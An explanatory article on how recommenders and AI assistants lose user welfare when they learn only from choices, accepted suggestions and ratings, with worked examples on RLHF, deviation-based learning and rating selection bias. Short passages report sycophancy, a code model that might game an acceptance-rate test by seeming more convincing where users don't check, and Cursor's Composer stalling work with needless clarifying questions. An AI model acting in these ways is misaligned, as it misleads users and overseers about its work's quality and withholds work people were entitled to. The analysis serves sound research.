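# Efficiency losses when AI systems learn preferences only from users' choices and ratings

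## What choices and ratings can tell a system, and how a welfare loss is measured

Recommender systems, or recommenders, select or rank items, routes or actions for a user. Online shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to queue songs, and map applications to suggest routes. An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. To find out what users want, the companies behind both kinds of system rely mostly on things users do in passing, such as clicking, accepting a suggestion, pressing "like", or giving stars or a thumbs-up. Each of these is an approval signal, meaning any user action that a system treats as endorsement.

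Users' choices and ratings are plentiful, easy to collect, and informative. But a system that learns only from them can settle on options that leave users worse off than other options it could have offered. This welfare loss, or efficiency loss, is the welfare users could have had from the available options minus the welfare they got.

### The learning cycle

Recommenders and assistants both learn in a cycle. The system shows the user something, the user makes a choice or gives a rating, and the system updates its estimate of what the user wants before showing something new.

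*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates this cycle, starting from real shopping and music-listening data. The recommender scores every item for every user and lists the highest-scoring ones. With a certain probability (the "adoption rate"), the user picks from that list and is more likely to pick items with higher scores. Otherwise the user picks without the recommender's help from a limited set of items, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% come from the user's own history and 20% are random items the user has never tried. At the end of each period, the recommender retrains on users' choices and the lists change.

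The simulation deliberately leaves out ratings. Many people never rate anything, as Barlacchi and colleagues point out, while platforms record purchases and plays continuously, so the behavioural record is much fuller than the record of opinions. But it is also skewed towards items the system already recommends. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a type of loop in which only recommended items receive feedback, which then enters the training data. Items that are never recommended therefore produce no evidence that users would like them.

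For an assistant, the item is a written response, and the update comes when the developer retrains the model on a batch of judgements.

### Four signals and what each leaves out

A choice is the selection of one option from several. It leaves out options that weren't offered, what the user believed about the options, and how things went afterwards. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows an influencer's tip to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. The visit still looks like a success in the data.

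An accepted suggestion is weaker evidence of a user's preferences than a choice among several options, because the user only accepts or declines one. A driver who follows the proposed route may never have looked at another. Acceptance shows at most that the suggestion seemed better than ignoring it or searching further.

Users usually rate an item after experiencing it, so ratings can record disappointment that choices don't show. But a rating scores one item in isolation, and an average rating blends people with different tastes. Two users who visit the same places may differ a good deal in how far they will travel for a good meal, and a restaurant's 4.6-star average doesn't show that difference.

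In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options side by side and marks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that this method is appealing because people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The comparison doesn't record whether either answer was good, and often doesn't record how large the difference was. Some interfaces ask for a graded rating (Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie option for early versions of its assistant, Claude), but developers mostly reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

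### The revealed-preference assumption

Inferring what users want from any of these signals requires an assumption, usually one taken from economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, cautions that the name "revealed preference" covers several sharply different theories. The version that matters for learning systems holds that a user who picks X when Y was on offer wants X at least as much as Y.

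Economists test such choices for consistency. If you choose X when Y is available, you should not later choose Y when X is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. This breaks the rule, but it isn't odd, because the guest learned something about the friend from the new offer. Someone who saw only the choices, without knowing the guest's beliefs, would be misled.

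Machine learning has taken over a softer form of the assumption, one that allows for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility U:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β × expected U(c))

When β is zero, people choose at random. As β grows, they come ever closer to always taking the best option. Many recommender papers go a step further, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, and presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding. (Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits.)

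This model handles random errors well because they average out in a large enough sample. It does not handle consistent errors in one direction, such as a weakness for whatever is framed as a bargain. With such errors, more data only reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. A more basic problem is that inferring preferences from choices requires some assumption about how people choose, which has to come from outside the choice data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own wants.

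Four conditions matter most for whether a system can safely infer what users want from their choices. Users must be informed about what they are choosing, which is plausible for two pieces of candy but much less so for a university degree, where the choice depends on what they believe it will lead to. Their wants must be stable, at least from when the system collects the signal until it acts on it. They must know their options, since nobody can reveal a preference for a song they have never come across. And the system must not influence what they want.

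That last condition is the easiest to overlook because standard designs assume it. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that common recommender architectures treat a viewer's preferences as a fixed quantity to estimate. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) raises the possibility that interacting with a recommender helps construct those preferences.

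Dean and colleagues offer a toy model of a video service that shows how wrong a system can be if it treats a viewer's attention span as fixed. Watch time equals video quality times attention span, and each new attention span equals half the old one plus the quality of the video just shown. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the service then switches to videos of quality 0.5, a system that treats attention as fixed would predict that watch time halves, to 1. But attention also falls to 1, so watch time settles at 0.5, a quarter of its original level.

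### Reward models and RLHF

Assistants learn from approval mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to score responses in line with those choices. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly. No human needs to look at the responses in this stage because the reward model replaces the raters.

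The link between verdicts and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

Say response a scores 2 and response b scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73: raters should prefer a about 73 times in 100. Training runs the same calculation backwards. If raters preferred a in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model should place a about one point above b. (This is the Boltzmann model again, with two options and β equal to 1.)

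The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot establish a score below which a response is bad. The size of the difference reflects how predictably people pick a over b, not how much they care. If nearly everyone prefers a, the difference will be large even if they prefer it only slightly.

A reward model also has to combine many factors into one score. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The mathematical case for a single score rests on a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a single utility function. Lambert thinks essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change during labelling and depend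 on how the question is framed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters typically judge whether a response meets a standard the developer has set, such as truthfulness or following instructions, rather than report what they themselves want as users. A good standard can steer the model away from responses that merely please, but it also makes the score a less direct measure of the welfare of the person who later uses the assistant.

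### Welfare loss and regret

Suppose a recommender shows 1,000 users an option worth 0.5 to each of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, when an option worth 0.6 is available. Each user loses 0.1, and the total welfare loss is 100.

Regret is the welfare loss added up over all rounds in which a system acts while it learns. If the recommender shows the weaker option every day for ten days, losing 100 each day, regret reaches 1,000. If it finds the better option after three days and switches, regret stops at 300. The shape of the regret curve matters as much as its height, because the curve flattens once the system has learned which option is better. If regret keeps climbing by 100 a day, the system has not learned this and may never do so without some exploration, which means showing an option in order to learn about it, although another currently looks better.

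The sum involves an implicit decision about how much each user's welfare counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) defines welfare as an average of users' utilities in which a planner chooses each user's weight. If the better option is worth 0.9 to half of the users and 0.3 to the other half, its average is still 0.6, so with equal weights the loss from showing everyone the 0.5 option is still 100. But if the planner gives the second half twice the weight, both options total 750 and there is no loss.

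The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. A recommender that could tell the two halves apart would show each half its better option and reach 700 with equal weights. The original choice loses 200 against that benchmark.

A recommender can become very good at predicting clicks without reducing the loss of 100. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a system that maximises accuracy is already maximising a peculiar welfare function, in which a correct prediction is worth the same to every user and nothing else has any value.

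### Rival standards of welfare

Someone still has to say what the 0.5 and the 0.6 measure, and philosophers and economists do not agree on that.

The standard closest to revealed preference is satisfied choices, under which people are well off to the extent that they get what they choose. Using it respects users and requires no data beyond their behaviour. A loss can still occur under this standard when the system leaves a preferred option off the list, but a user's pick from the list is never a mistake, which is hard to accept in the case of the person stuck in traffic.

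Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues for counting informed preferences instead, those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement. Critics object that nobody can reconstruct such preferences without bringing in their own views about what is good for people. Fumagalli replies in part that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much a person needs to know can vary with the choice. This reply seems right for everyday recommendations, since we don't need to know everything to see that a driver would have wanted to know about the traffic. The objection is stronger against *ideal* preferences, those a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers, because such a person might have little in common with the actual user.

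Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a limit to informed preferences. When wants change through drift or an addictive environment, the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones, so information gives no basis for choosing between them. They would rather have an assistant follow the norms of good assistance than any set of preferences. They also distinguish what people say when asked from what is good for them and from what they would endorse all things considered. For instance, even if most users enjoyed a model that writes copyrighted stories on demand, that would not make building one right overall.

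Another standard is later wellbeing, meaning how happy or satisfied people turn out to be. It has the advantage that researchers can ask people about it directly. Critics object that people can be content despite deprivation or oppression. Some philosophers therefore prefer a list of goods, such as health, education and friendship, that count whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

The size of a welfare loss depends on the standard used to measure it. Suppose 1,000 people choose the restaurant across town and later rate the evening at 0.5, but would have rated the café at 0.6. Measured by satisfied choices, the loss is zero, because everyone got what they chose. Measured by later wellbeing, it is 100, or 0.1 per person. Suppose also that 400 of them would have picked the café had they known about the traffic, while the other 600 would still have gone to support a friend who cooks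 there. Measured by informed preferences, only the 400 lost anything, so the loss is 40.

Under most of these standards, treating choices and ratings as a guide to welfare can fail in seven ways. Learning can stall when users just follow the recommendation. The people who rate, and the things they rate, may not be a fair sample, and systems may retrain on data that their own output has shaped. People may choose things they do not value, reward assistants for agreeing with them (sycophancy), or rate advice before they know how it turned out. Finally, pooling many users' comparisons discards how strongly each user cares, which can lower the average result (distortion).

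## Why learning stops when users follow the recommendation

A map app has live traffic data that drivers lack, but local drivers know things that may be missing from the app, such as where rocks tend to fall. If locals avoid a road because of rockfalls, it will be nearly empty, and an app that relies mainly on traffic data will recommend it. When a local driver ignores that recommendation, the app gets evidence of a problem with the road before anyone has an accident.

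In *Deviation-Based Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2021) propose training recommenders only on whether knowledgeable users follow their recommendations or deviate from them. The system receives no ratings or information about how a trip went. This works at first, but learning nearly stops once the recommendations are fairly good, because even experts then do best to follow them, including the wrong ones.

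### Who knows what

In the model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Option B always pays 0. Option A pays

x × θ + z

Here θ (theta) is a fixed number between -1 and 1 that every user knows and the recommender has to learn. In the driving example, it stands for the lasting features of the roads. The number x describes the user's trip, and both the user and the recommender can see it. The number z stands for current traffic, which only the recommender can see. Both x and z are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. About two thirds of draws fall between -1 and 1, and only about one in 16,000 falls beyond 4 in either direction.

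The recommender starts with a range of -1 to 1 for θ and narrows it as users make choices. Its estimate, m, is the midpoint of the remaining range. Under Komiyama and Noda's straightforward policy, it recommends A if x × m + z is above 0, and B otherwise.

Users can't see z, but they can infer something about it from the recommendation. If x is 1 and the estimate is 0.4, a recommendation of B means that z is below -0.4. The user works out the average value of z in such cases, adds it to x × θ, and picks A only if the total is above 0.

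### Why an expert follows a flawed recommendation

Suppose the true value of θ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4. For a user with x = 1, A is the better option whenever z is above -0.5, but the system recommends it only when z is above -0.4. The recommendation is therefore wrong when z is between -0.5 and -0.4, which is the case for 3.6% of these users.

These users can't tell when the recommendation is wrong. When the system recommends B, they know only that z is below -0.4. Across all such cases z averages -1.07, so A is worth 0.5 - 1.07 = -0.57 on average, and they sensibly take B. But the recommender receives the same response whether z was -2, which made B clearly right, or -0.45, which made B wrong.

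A user deviates only if x is so large that their knowledge of θ outweighs what the recommendation implies about z. For positive x, they reject a recommendation of B if

0.5x > φ(0.4x) / (1 - Φ(0.4x))

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. The right-hand side is how far below 0 the traffic term lies, on average, when the system recommends B. At x = 1 the two sides are 0.5 and 1.07. At x = 3 they are 1.50 and 1.69, and at x = 4 they are 2.00 and 2.02. The left side finally overtakes the right at about x = 4.16.

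Even then, the user deviates only if the system recommends B, which requires z to be below -0.4 × 4.16, or about -1.66. When x is positive, the user always follows a recommendation of A, because both what the user knows and what the recommendation implies favour A. For negative x, everything is mirrored. About 32 users in a million have an x beyond 4.16 in either direction, and about 4% of those also have a z extreme enough in the opposite direction, so about 1.3 users in a million deviate. On average, it would take more than 750,000 users to produce one deviation.

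Users lose about 0.0015 each on average because of the error, or 15 per 10,000 users. By comparison, someone with perfect information would gain about 0.45 per trip over always taking B. The loss per user is small and becomes serious only because it continues indefinitely.

Following can also narrow the recommender's range for θ, but only by ruling out values that would have led the user to deviate. This matters when the estimate is too high. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.4, no user would ever deviate, and the recommender could lower its estimate only by ruling out the higher values in this way. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, following narrowed the range more often than deviations did, but the recommender learned more from deviations overall. A deviation always cuts the range by more than half, while following always cuts it by less than half, and often not at all.

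### Why each improvement takes so much longer than the last

If the error is half as large, so that θ is 0.45 and the estimate is still 0.4, a user needs an x beyond about 6.4 to deviate. Only about one user in a trillion does.

When x is large and the system recommends B, z is below the cutoff by about 1/(m × x) on average. The user deviates from the recommendation only if x times the error in the estimate exceeds this gap, so x² must exceed about 1/(m × error). Halving the error therefore roughly doubles the x² needed for a user to deviate. In a normal distribution, the chance of an extreme x shrinks approximately as exp(-x²/2), so doubling x² roughly squares an already tiny probability.

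Komiyama and Noda prove a general version. If w is the width of the remaining range for θ, then once w is small, the probability that the next user's choice narrows it is at most

exp(-C / w)

for some constant C. The expected number of users needed for the next improvement therefore grows exponentially in 1/w. In one of their simulations, with a range 0.3 wide, not one of 10,000 trials taught the recommender anything.

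The loss per user shrinks much more slowly. The chance of a wrong recommendation and the size of the resulting loss are both proportional to the error, so the average loss per user is proportional to the error squared. Because the error barely shrinks, total loss (regret) grows nearly in proportion to the number of users.

### Adding an "on the fence" message

The problem in this model is that the recommender and its users can exchange very little information. If the recommender could send users z itself, they would choose perfectly and it would have nothing to learn. But few drivers could use a complete traffic report. Komiyama and Noda therefore ask how much a slightly richer message would help, and propose a policy with three messages instead of two. The system recommends A or B when one looks clearly better, and reports that it is "on the fence" when the estimated payoffs are within a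 small margin of each other.

Suppose the same user, with x = 1 and θ = 0.5, faces a recommender whose range for θ runs from 0.1 to 0.7, so its estimate is 0.4. Komiyama and Noda's simulations set the margin at a quarter of the width of the range, or 0.15 here. The user gets the "on the fence" message when z is between -0.55 and -0.25, which happens about 11% of the time. From the message, the user can tell that z is about -0.4. A is therefore worth about 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1, and the user picks it. A user with θ below 0.4 would have picked B, so the choice eliminates the lower half of the range. The estimate moves from 0.4 to about 0.55, which halves the error.

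The recommender has now learned from an ordinary user what it could otherwise have learned only from someone with a one-in-a-million combination of x and z. The user gave up very little, because the options were nearly equal.

The total loss under this policy never exceeds a fixed amount, however many users arrive. As the width w of the range shrinks, the system sends the message less often, so the wait for the next large improvement grows in proportion to 1/w. But the loss per user falls in proportion to w², so the loss during each wait is proportional to w. Each large improvement cuts w by at least a sixth, so the total loss is at most proportional to 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + ..., which sums to 6.

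Komiyama and Noda compare this policy with the straightforward one and with two others that also use only two messages. The table gives each policy's total loss, averaged over 5,000 simulated runs of 10,000 users each.

| Policy | What decides the message | How total loss grows | Loss after 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Which option looks better | Almost in proportion to the number of users | 11.82 |
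| Myopic | What gives the current user the highest expected payoff | Almost in proportion to the number of users | 12.37 |
| Exploration versus exploitation | At first, what narrows the range fastest; later, which option looks better | No faster than the logarithm of the number of users | 3.23 |
| Three messages | Which option looks better, or neither if they are close | Stops at a fixed limit | 0.127 |

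The third message cuts the loss of the straightforward policy by about 99%, mostly because the system learns faster. Giving each user better information contributes very little. At any given level of knowledge, the current user's loss under the three-message policy is still between half and two thirds of the loss under the myopic policy.

The myopic policy performs badly even though it serves each user in turn as well as two messages can. While the estimate is poor, the policy reports which road is emptier and leaves the rest of the decision to the driver. As the estimate improves, it shifts to reporting which road is better overall. From then on it is almost identical to the straightforward policy, and learning stalls in the same way. Drivers would also have to keep track of what the message means as its meaning changes.

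The exploration-versus-exploitation policy learns fastest. It sets its cutoff so that, if the current estimate is right, one of the two messages leaves the user almost indifferent between the options. The user's choice then halves the range of possible values. But the policy does this to every early user, including those for whom one option is plainly better, and they might reasonably stop using the app. Under the three-message policy, the app learns more slowly but asks for help only when the answer is useful and the user has little to lose.

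### How much depends on the assumptions

The users in the model are experts. Komiyama and Noda think a map app could meet this condition by learning only from people who live in an area and drive there often, then using what it learns to advise everyone else. That seems reasonable for roads, but it's harder to see who the experts would be on which song or medical explanation suits a particular person.

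The assumption about how users reason is much more demanding. Users have to know the rule behind the recommendation, including the recommender's current estimate, and infer the average z from it. Real drivers don't do this. If they simply trust the app, they deviate even less than the model predicts and the stall gets worse. If they distrust it, they deviate more, but for reasons that may have nothing to do with the road. The recommender permanently rules out every θ that doesn't fit a user's choice, so one such deviation could make it rule out the true value.

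De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model users who may reject good advice. A user first picks the best action they can find, then considers the assistant's suggestion. The better the suggestion looks to them, the more likely they are to switch, but a limited or mistaken understanding of the problem can make a good suggestion look bad. The assistant estimates the user's goals and biases together from their responses. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases. However, it needs a plausible model of the possible biases to start with, and De Peuter and Kaski tested it only on simulated users. Their method also favours advice that different kinds of users would respond to differently. A recommendation that everyone follows is useless for learning about users, as it is in Komiyama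 and Noda's model.

Having only two options matters less, because the argument still holds if there are many options but only two serious candidates for each user. With several unknown features instead of one θ, the exact estimate becomes very hard to compute, but approximations exist, and Komiyama and Noda expect their broad conclusions to hold. The exponential slowdown is more fragile, because it depends on extreme values of x being very rare. If unusual trips were common, as in heavy-tailed distributions, experts would deviate more often and learning might not stall.

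### Users who are still finding out what they like

Many users, such as people new to a video app, have to try some options to find out what they enjoy. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models such a user, who accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time. Accepting shows the user how good the option was, with some random variation, but the system receives only the acceptance. The options are best thought of as kinds of item, since few people want to watch the same video repeatedly.

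The user keeps a range of plausible values for each option, centred on their average experience of it so far. In the standard version, the range extends in each direction by

√(2 × ln N / n)

where N is the total number of recommendations the user has accepted and n is the number they have accepted for that option. The user rejects an option only if its whole range lies below the range of some other option.

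Suppose comedy has averaged 1.0 and cookery 0.4. After 50 acceptances of each, the ranges are 0.57 to 1.43 for comedy and -0.03 to 0.83 for cookery. They overlap, so the user still accepts cookery. After 200 of each, the ranges are 0.76 to 1.24 and 0.16 to 0.64. They no longer overlap, and the user starts rejecting cookery. Until then, the system gets the same response to both, even though comedy is much better, because acceptance in this model means only that the user hasn't yet ruled an option out.

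Rejections are more informative than acceptances, but early rejections are unreliable because a few bad experiences can put a user off a good option. Yao and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts by building up the user's experience. It recommends each option until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and it returns to rejected options in later rounds. Once the user has accepted enough recommendations, the algorithm permanently drops any option the user rejects. It keeps recommending whichever remaining option the user has accepted least often until only one is left, which is its answer.

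The system can learn this way, but it needs many recommendations. Let δ be the acceptable probability of picking the wrong option. If the system could see how much the user enjoyed each item, the number of recommendations needed would grow with log(1/δ). With only acceptances and rejections, it grows with 1/δ for a user of the standard type, and Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies log(1/δ) by 3 and 1/δ by 100. The difference arises because the user also learns slowly, and the system can't rely on a rejection until the user has enough experience. In simulations with 100 options, halving δ from 1% to 0.5% roughly doubled the average number of recommendations, from 20,344 to 40,246.

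Algorithms that ignore the user's learning did worse than the two-phase algorithm in simulations with five options and δ at 5%. The two-phase algorithm found the best option every time. Recommending options evenly and then choosing the one with the most acceptances succeeded only 60% of the time. A leading algorithm designed for stable feedback succeeded 98% of the time but needed about 40% more recommendations. Yao and colleagues also tested users who made one decision in ten at random, after changing the two-phase algorithm to wait for several rejections before dropping an option. It still succeeded in 99% of five-option cases, but in only 91% of cases with 100 options and δ at 10%.

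*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a system with more control. A multi-armed bandit is the standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In this version, the user asks for an option, but the system decides which one the user gets. The user then sees the reward, but the system observes only what the user asked for.

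If a user already knows what they want and just makes occasional mistakes, the system can always provide the option they have requested most often, and its total loss stays finite. Chan and colleagues prove that the same method can fail permanently with a user who is still learning. For example, suppose a visit to an old café is always worth 0.5, while a visit to a new one is worth 1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. If the user's first visit to the new café is worth 0, and they always pick what has been best so far, they will never ask for it again. A system that treats these requests as an expert's choices will keep sending the user to the old café, losing an average of 0.1 per visit.

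Chan and colleagues simulated users choosing among four options over 50 rounds, with each option paying 1 or 0. One type of user picks the option that has done best so far, except for one random choice in ten. An assistant trained with the correct model of this user raised the user's total reward by 2.13, while one that modeled the user as an expert lowered it by 3.95. Treating a learner as an expert was worse than giving no help for four of the five learning strategies they tested.

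A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. A user who sticks with an option after a win and switches after a loss performs poorly alone because they keep abandoning good options. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last round was a win, which is all the information it lacked. With help, this user's total loss was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across strategies, the more a user's early choices revealed about the best option, the lower the loss with assistance (a correlation of -0.82).

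In a variant where the system could choose for the user or let the user choose, the trained assistant first tried options on the user's behalf, then watched what the user picked, and finally provided the option that seemed best. This resembles Yao and colleagues' two phases. But all these results come from simulated users following simple strategies. An assistant that assumes the wrong learning strategy can do harm, and nobody knows exactly which strategy real users follow.

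### Training coding assistants on accepted suggestions

Coding assistants produce accept and reject signals on a very large scale. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on these signals and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next.

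Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%, although the real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors. Other developers have used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

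Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Programmers benefited from fewer unwanted interruptions, but neither figure measures whether the accepted code worked. Users also couldn't accept good suggestions that the model withheld, so the acceptance rate doesn't reflect them.

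Komiyama and Noda warn companies not to judge a recommender by how often users follow it. In the worked case with θ at 0.5 and the estimate at 0.4, more than 99.999% of users follow the recommendation, although it is wrong for 2.6% of them. Programmers are better off than those drivers because they can read a suggestion before accepting it. The warning probably applies most to long suggestions or unfamiliar code, where checking takes effort and people rely on the assistant instead. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, documentation for the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, describes a training process for code completion in which developers release the new model if its acceptance rate beats the old one's. A model could pass that test by becoming more convincing in the cases that programmers don't check.

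Rewards that depend on users' responses can also make an assistant too cautious. In March 2026 Cursor described this problem in Composer, its agent for larger coding tasks, whose reward depended partly on the edits it made. Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so training taught it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, like the "on the fence" message. But nothing in Composer's reward limited the questions, whereas in Komiyama and Noda's policy the margin for that message shrinks as the estimate improves. The rate of edits fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

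The company also tracked what happened after an edit. According to a summary by daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is better evidence of its value than whether the programmer accepted it, because it also reflects problems found later.

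## Selection bias in who rates and what gets rated

A coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions gets no information about the ones it withheld. Star ratings have even more gaps, because a person has to come across an item, decide to try it, and then bother to rate it.

Suppose a woman using a film service has a 50% chance of coming across a film she would love, a 40% chance of then watching it, and a 40% chance of then rating it. For a film she would dislike, the chances are 20%, 10% and 10%. Multiplying these chances gives the propensity, the probability that the system gets her rating, which is 8% for the film she would love and 0.2% for the one she would dislike. Each step favours the film she would love by at most four to one, but together they favour it by 40 to one. The ratings are therefore not a random sample of the experiences they are meant to represent, and the resulting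 error is called selection bias.

### How a 3.5-star average becomes 4.4

The last filter can do a lot of damage alone. Suppose 100 people watch a film. Fifty are satisfied and would give it 5 stars, and fifty are dissatisfied and would give it 2, so the true mean is 3.5. Satisfied viewers rate with probability 0.4 and dissatisfied viewers with probability 0.1. On average, the service receives 20 five-star ratings and 5 two-star ratings, and the visible mean is

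(20 × 5 + 5 × 2) / 25 = 4.4

A larger audience wouldn't correct the average. With 100,000 viewers, the service would have about 25,000 ratings, and they would still average 4.4. Suppose another film would get 4 stars from everyone who watched it. A recommender that ranks films by their visible averages will recommend the first film, and its viewers will enjoy it half a star less, on average, than they would have enjoyed the other.

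### Evidence from random songs

Much early work on recommenders assumed that absent ratings are "missing at random". *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) explains that under this assumption, the probability of a rating being absent doesn't depend on its value or on the value of any other absent rating, though it may depend on ratings the system already has. For example, the system can allow for a listener who has rated forty jazz albums going on to rate more jazz. But if he never rates songs that bore him, the system can't allow for the missing ratings, which are "missing not at random".

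Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the ratings, training it on the rest, and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. This doesn't reveal selection bias, because the hidden ratings were selected in the same way as the others.

A better test requires ratings of items that people did not pick. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected such ratings from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first presented in 2007). Their study, run in August and September 2006, asked each of 35,786 participants to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs on that list while using the radio.

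Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the randomly chosen songs than for the songs these users had rated in normal use. In about 1,700 cases, a user had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well, so the users hadn't simply become stricter.

About 65% of users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. While 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", the figure was 73% for songs they liked, 37% for songs they felt neutral about, 64% for songs they didn't like and 78% for songs they hated. Indifference discouraged rating more than dislike did. These differences look too small to make high ratings many times more common than low ones, so most of the gap probably arose before users decided whether to rate. Users could steer their stations towards music they liked, and they seldom heard the rest.

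Marlin and Zemel then modelled why ratings are missing. One of their methods learns listeners' tastes and, for each of the five star values, the probability that a listener will rate a song they would give that value. Another adds an adjustment for each song, since a service may promote some songs more than others. They trained both methods on ratings of songs that listeners chose themselves and tested them on ratings of randomly selected songs. Both predicted ratings and ranked songs better than standard methods that ignored why ratings were missing.

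### Weighting each rating by its propensity

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a simpler correction, based on a comparison between recommending an item and giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see what happened only to the people who received it and want to know what would have happened to everyone else. Survey researchers and medical statisticians had long dealt with this problem by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely appear in the data.

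The method is called inverse-propensity weighting. Let N be the number of experiences, y the rating that a person would give, and p the propensity. The estimate of the true mean is

(1/N) × the sum of y/p over the ratings received

This works because a viewer who rates with probability p adds y/p to the sum when she rates and nothing when she doesn't. Her average contribution is p × y/p = y, which is what she would add if everyone rated. The same holds for every viewer, so the estimate is right on average.

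| Viewers | Stars | Propensity | Ratings received | Weight of each rating | Viewers represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 satisfied | 5 | 0.4 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 50 dissatisfied | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The weighted sum is 50 × 5 + 50 × 2 = 350, and dividing by 100 viewers gives 3.5.

A recommender can use the same weights when it learns to predict ratings, counting each prediction error 1/p times so that errors about rarely rated kinds of experience are not undercounted.

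### Where the weights come from, and how they fail

When an advertising system picks its adverts partly at random, the probability of showing each one is known because the system set it. But users decide for themselves what to watch and rate, so the probability that a given rating is observed, called its propensity, has to be estimated.

One way is to ask a small random sample of viewers. In the film example, the sample would show that half of all viewers think the film deserves 5 stars. The service already knows that 80% of its ratings are 5 stars and that 25% of viewers rate. The propensity of a satisfied viewer is therefore

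0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.4

and the same sum for dissatisfied viewers gives 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1. For one film this is pointless, since the sample already shows that the mean is 3.5. It becomes useful if the same propensities hold for thousands of other films.

Schnabel and colleagues also estimate propensities without a random sample, using recorded information about users and items, such as a shopper's age or whether the shop promoted a coat. This method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to rate whether or not they were satisfied. The assumption fails if dissatisfaction itself discourages people from rating.

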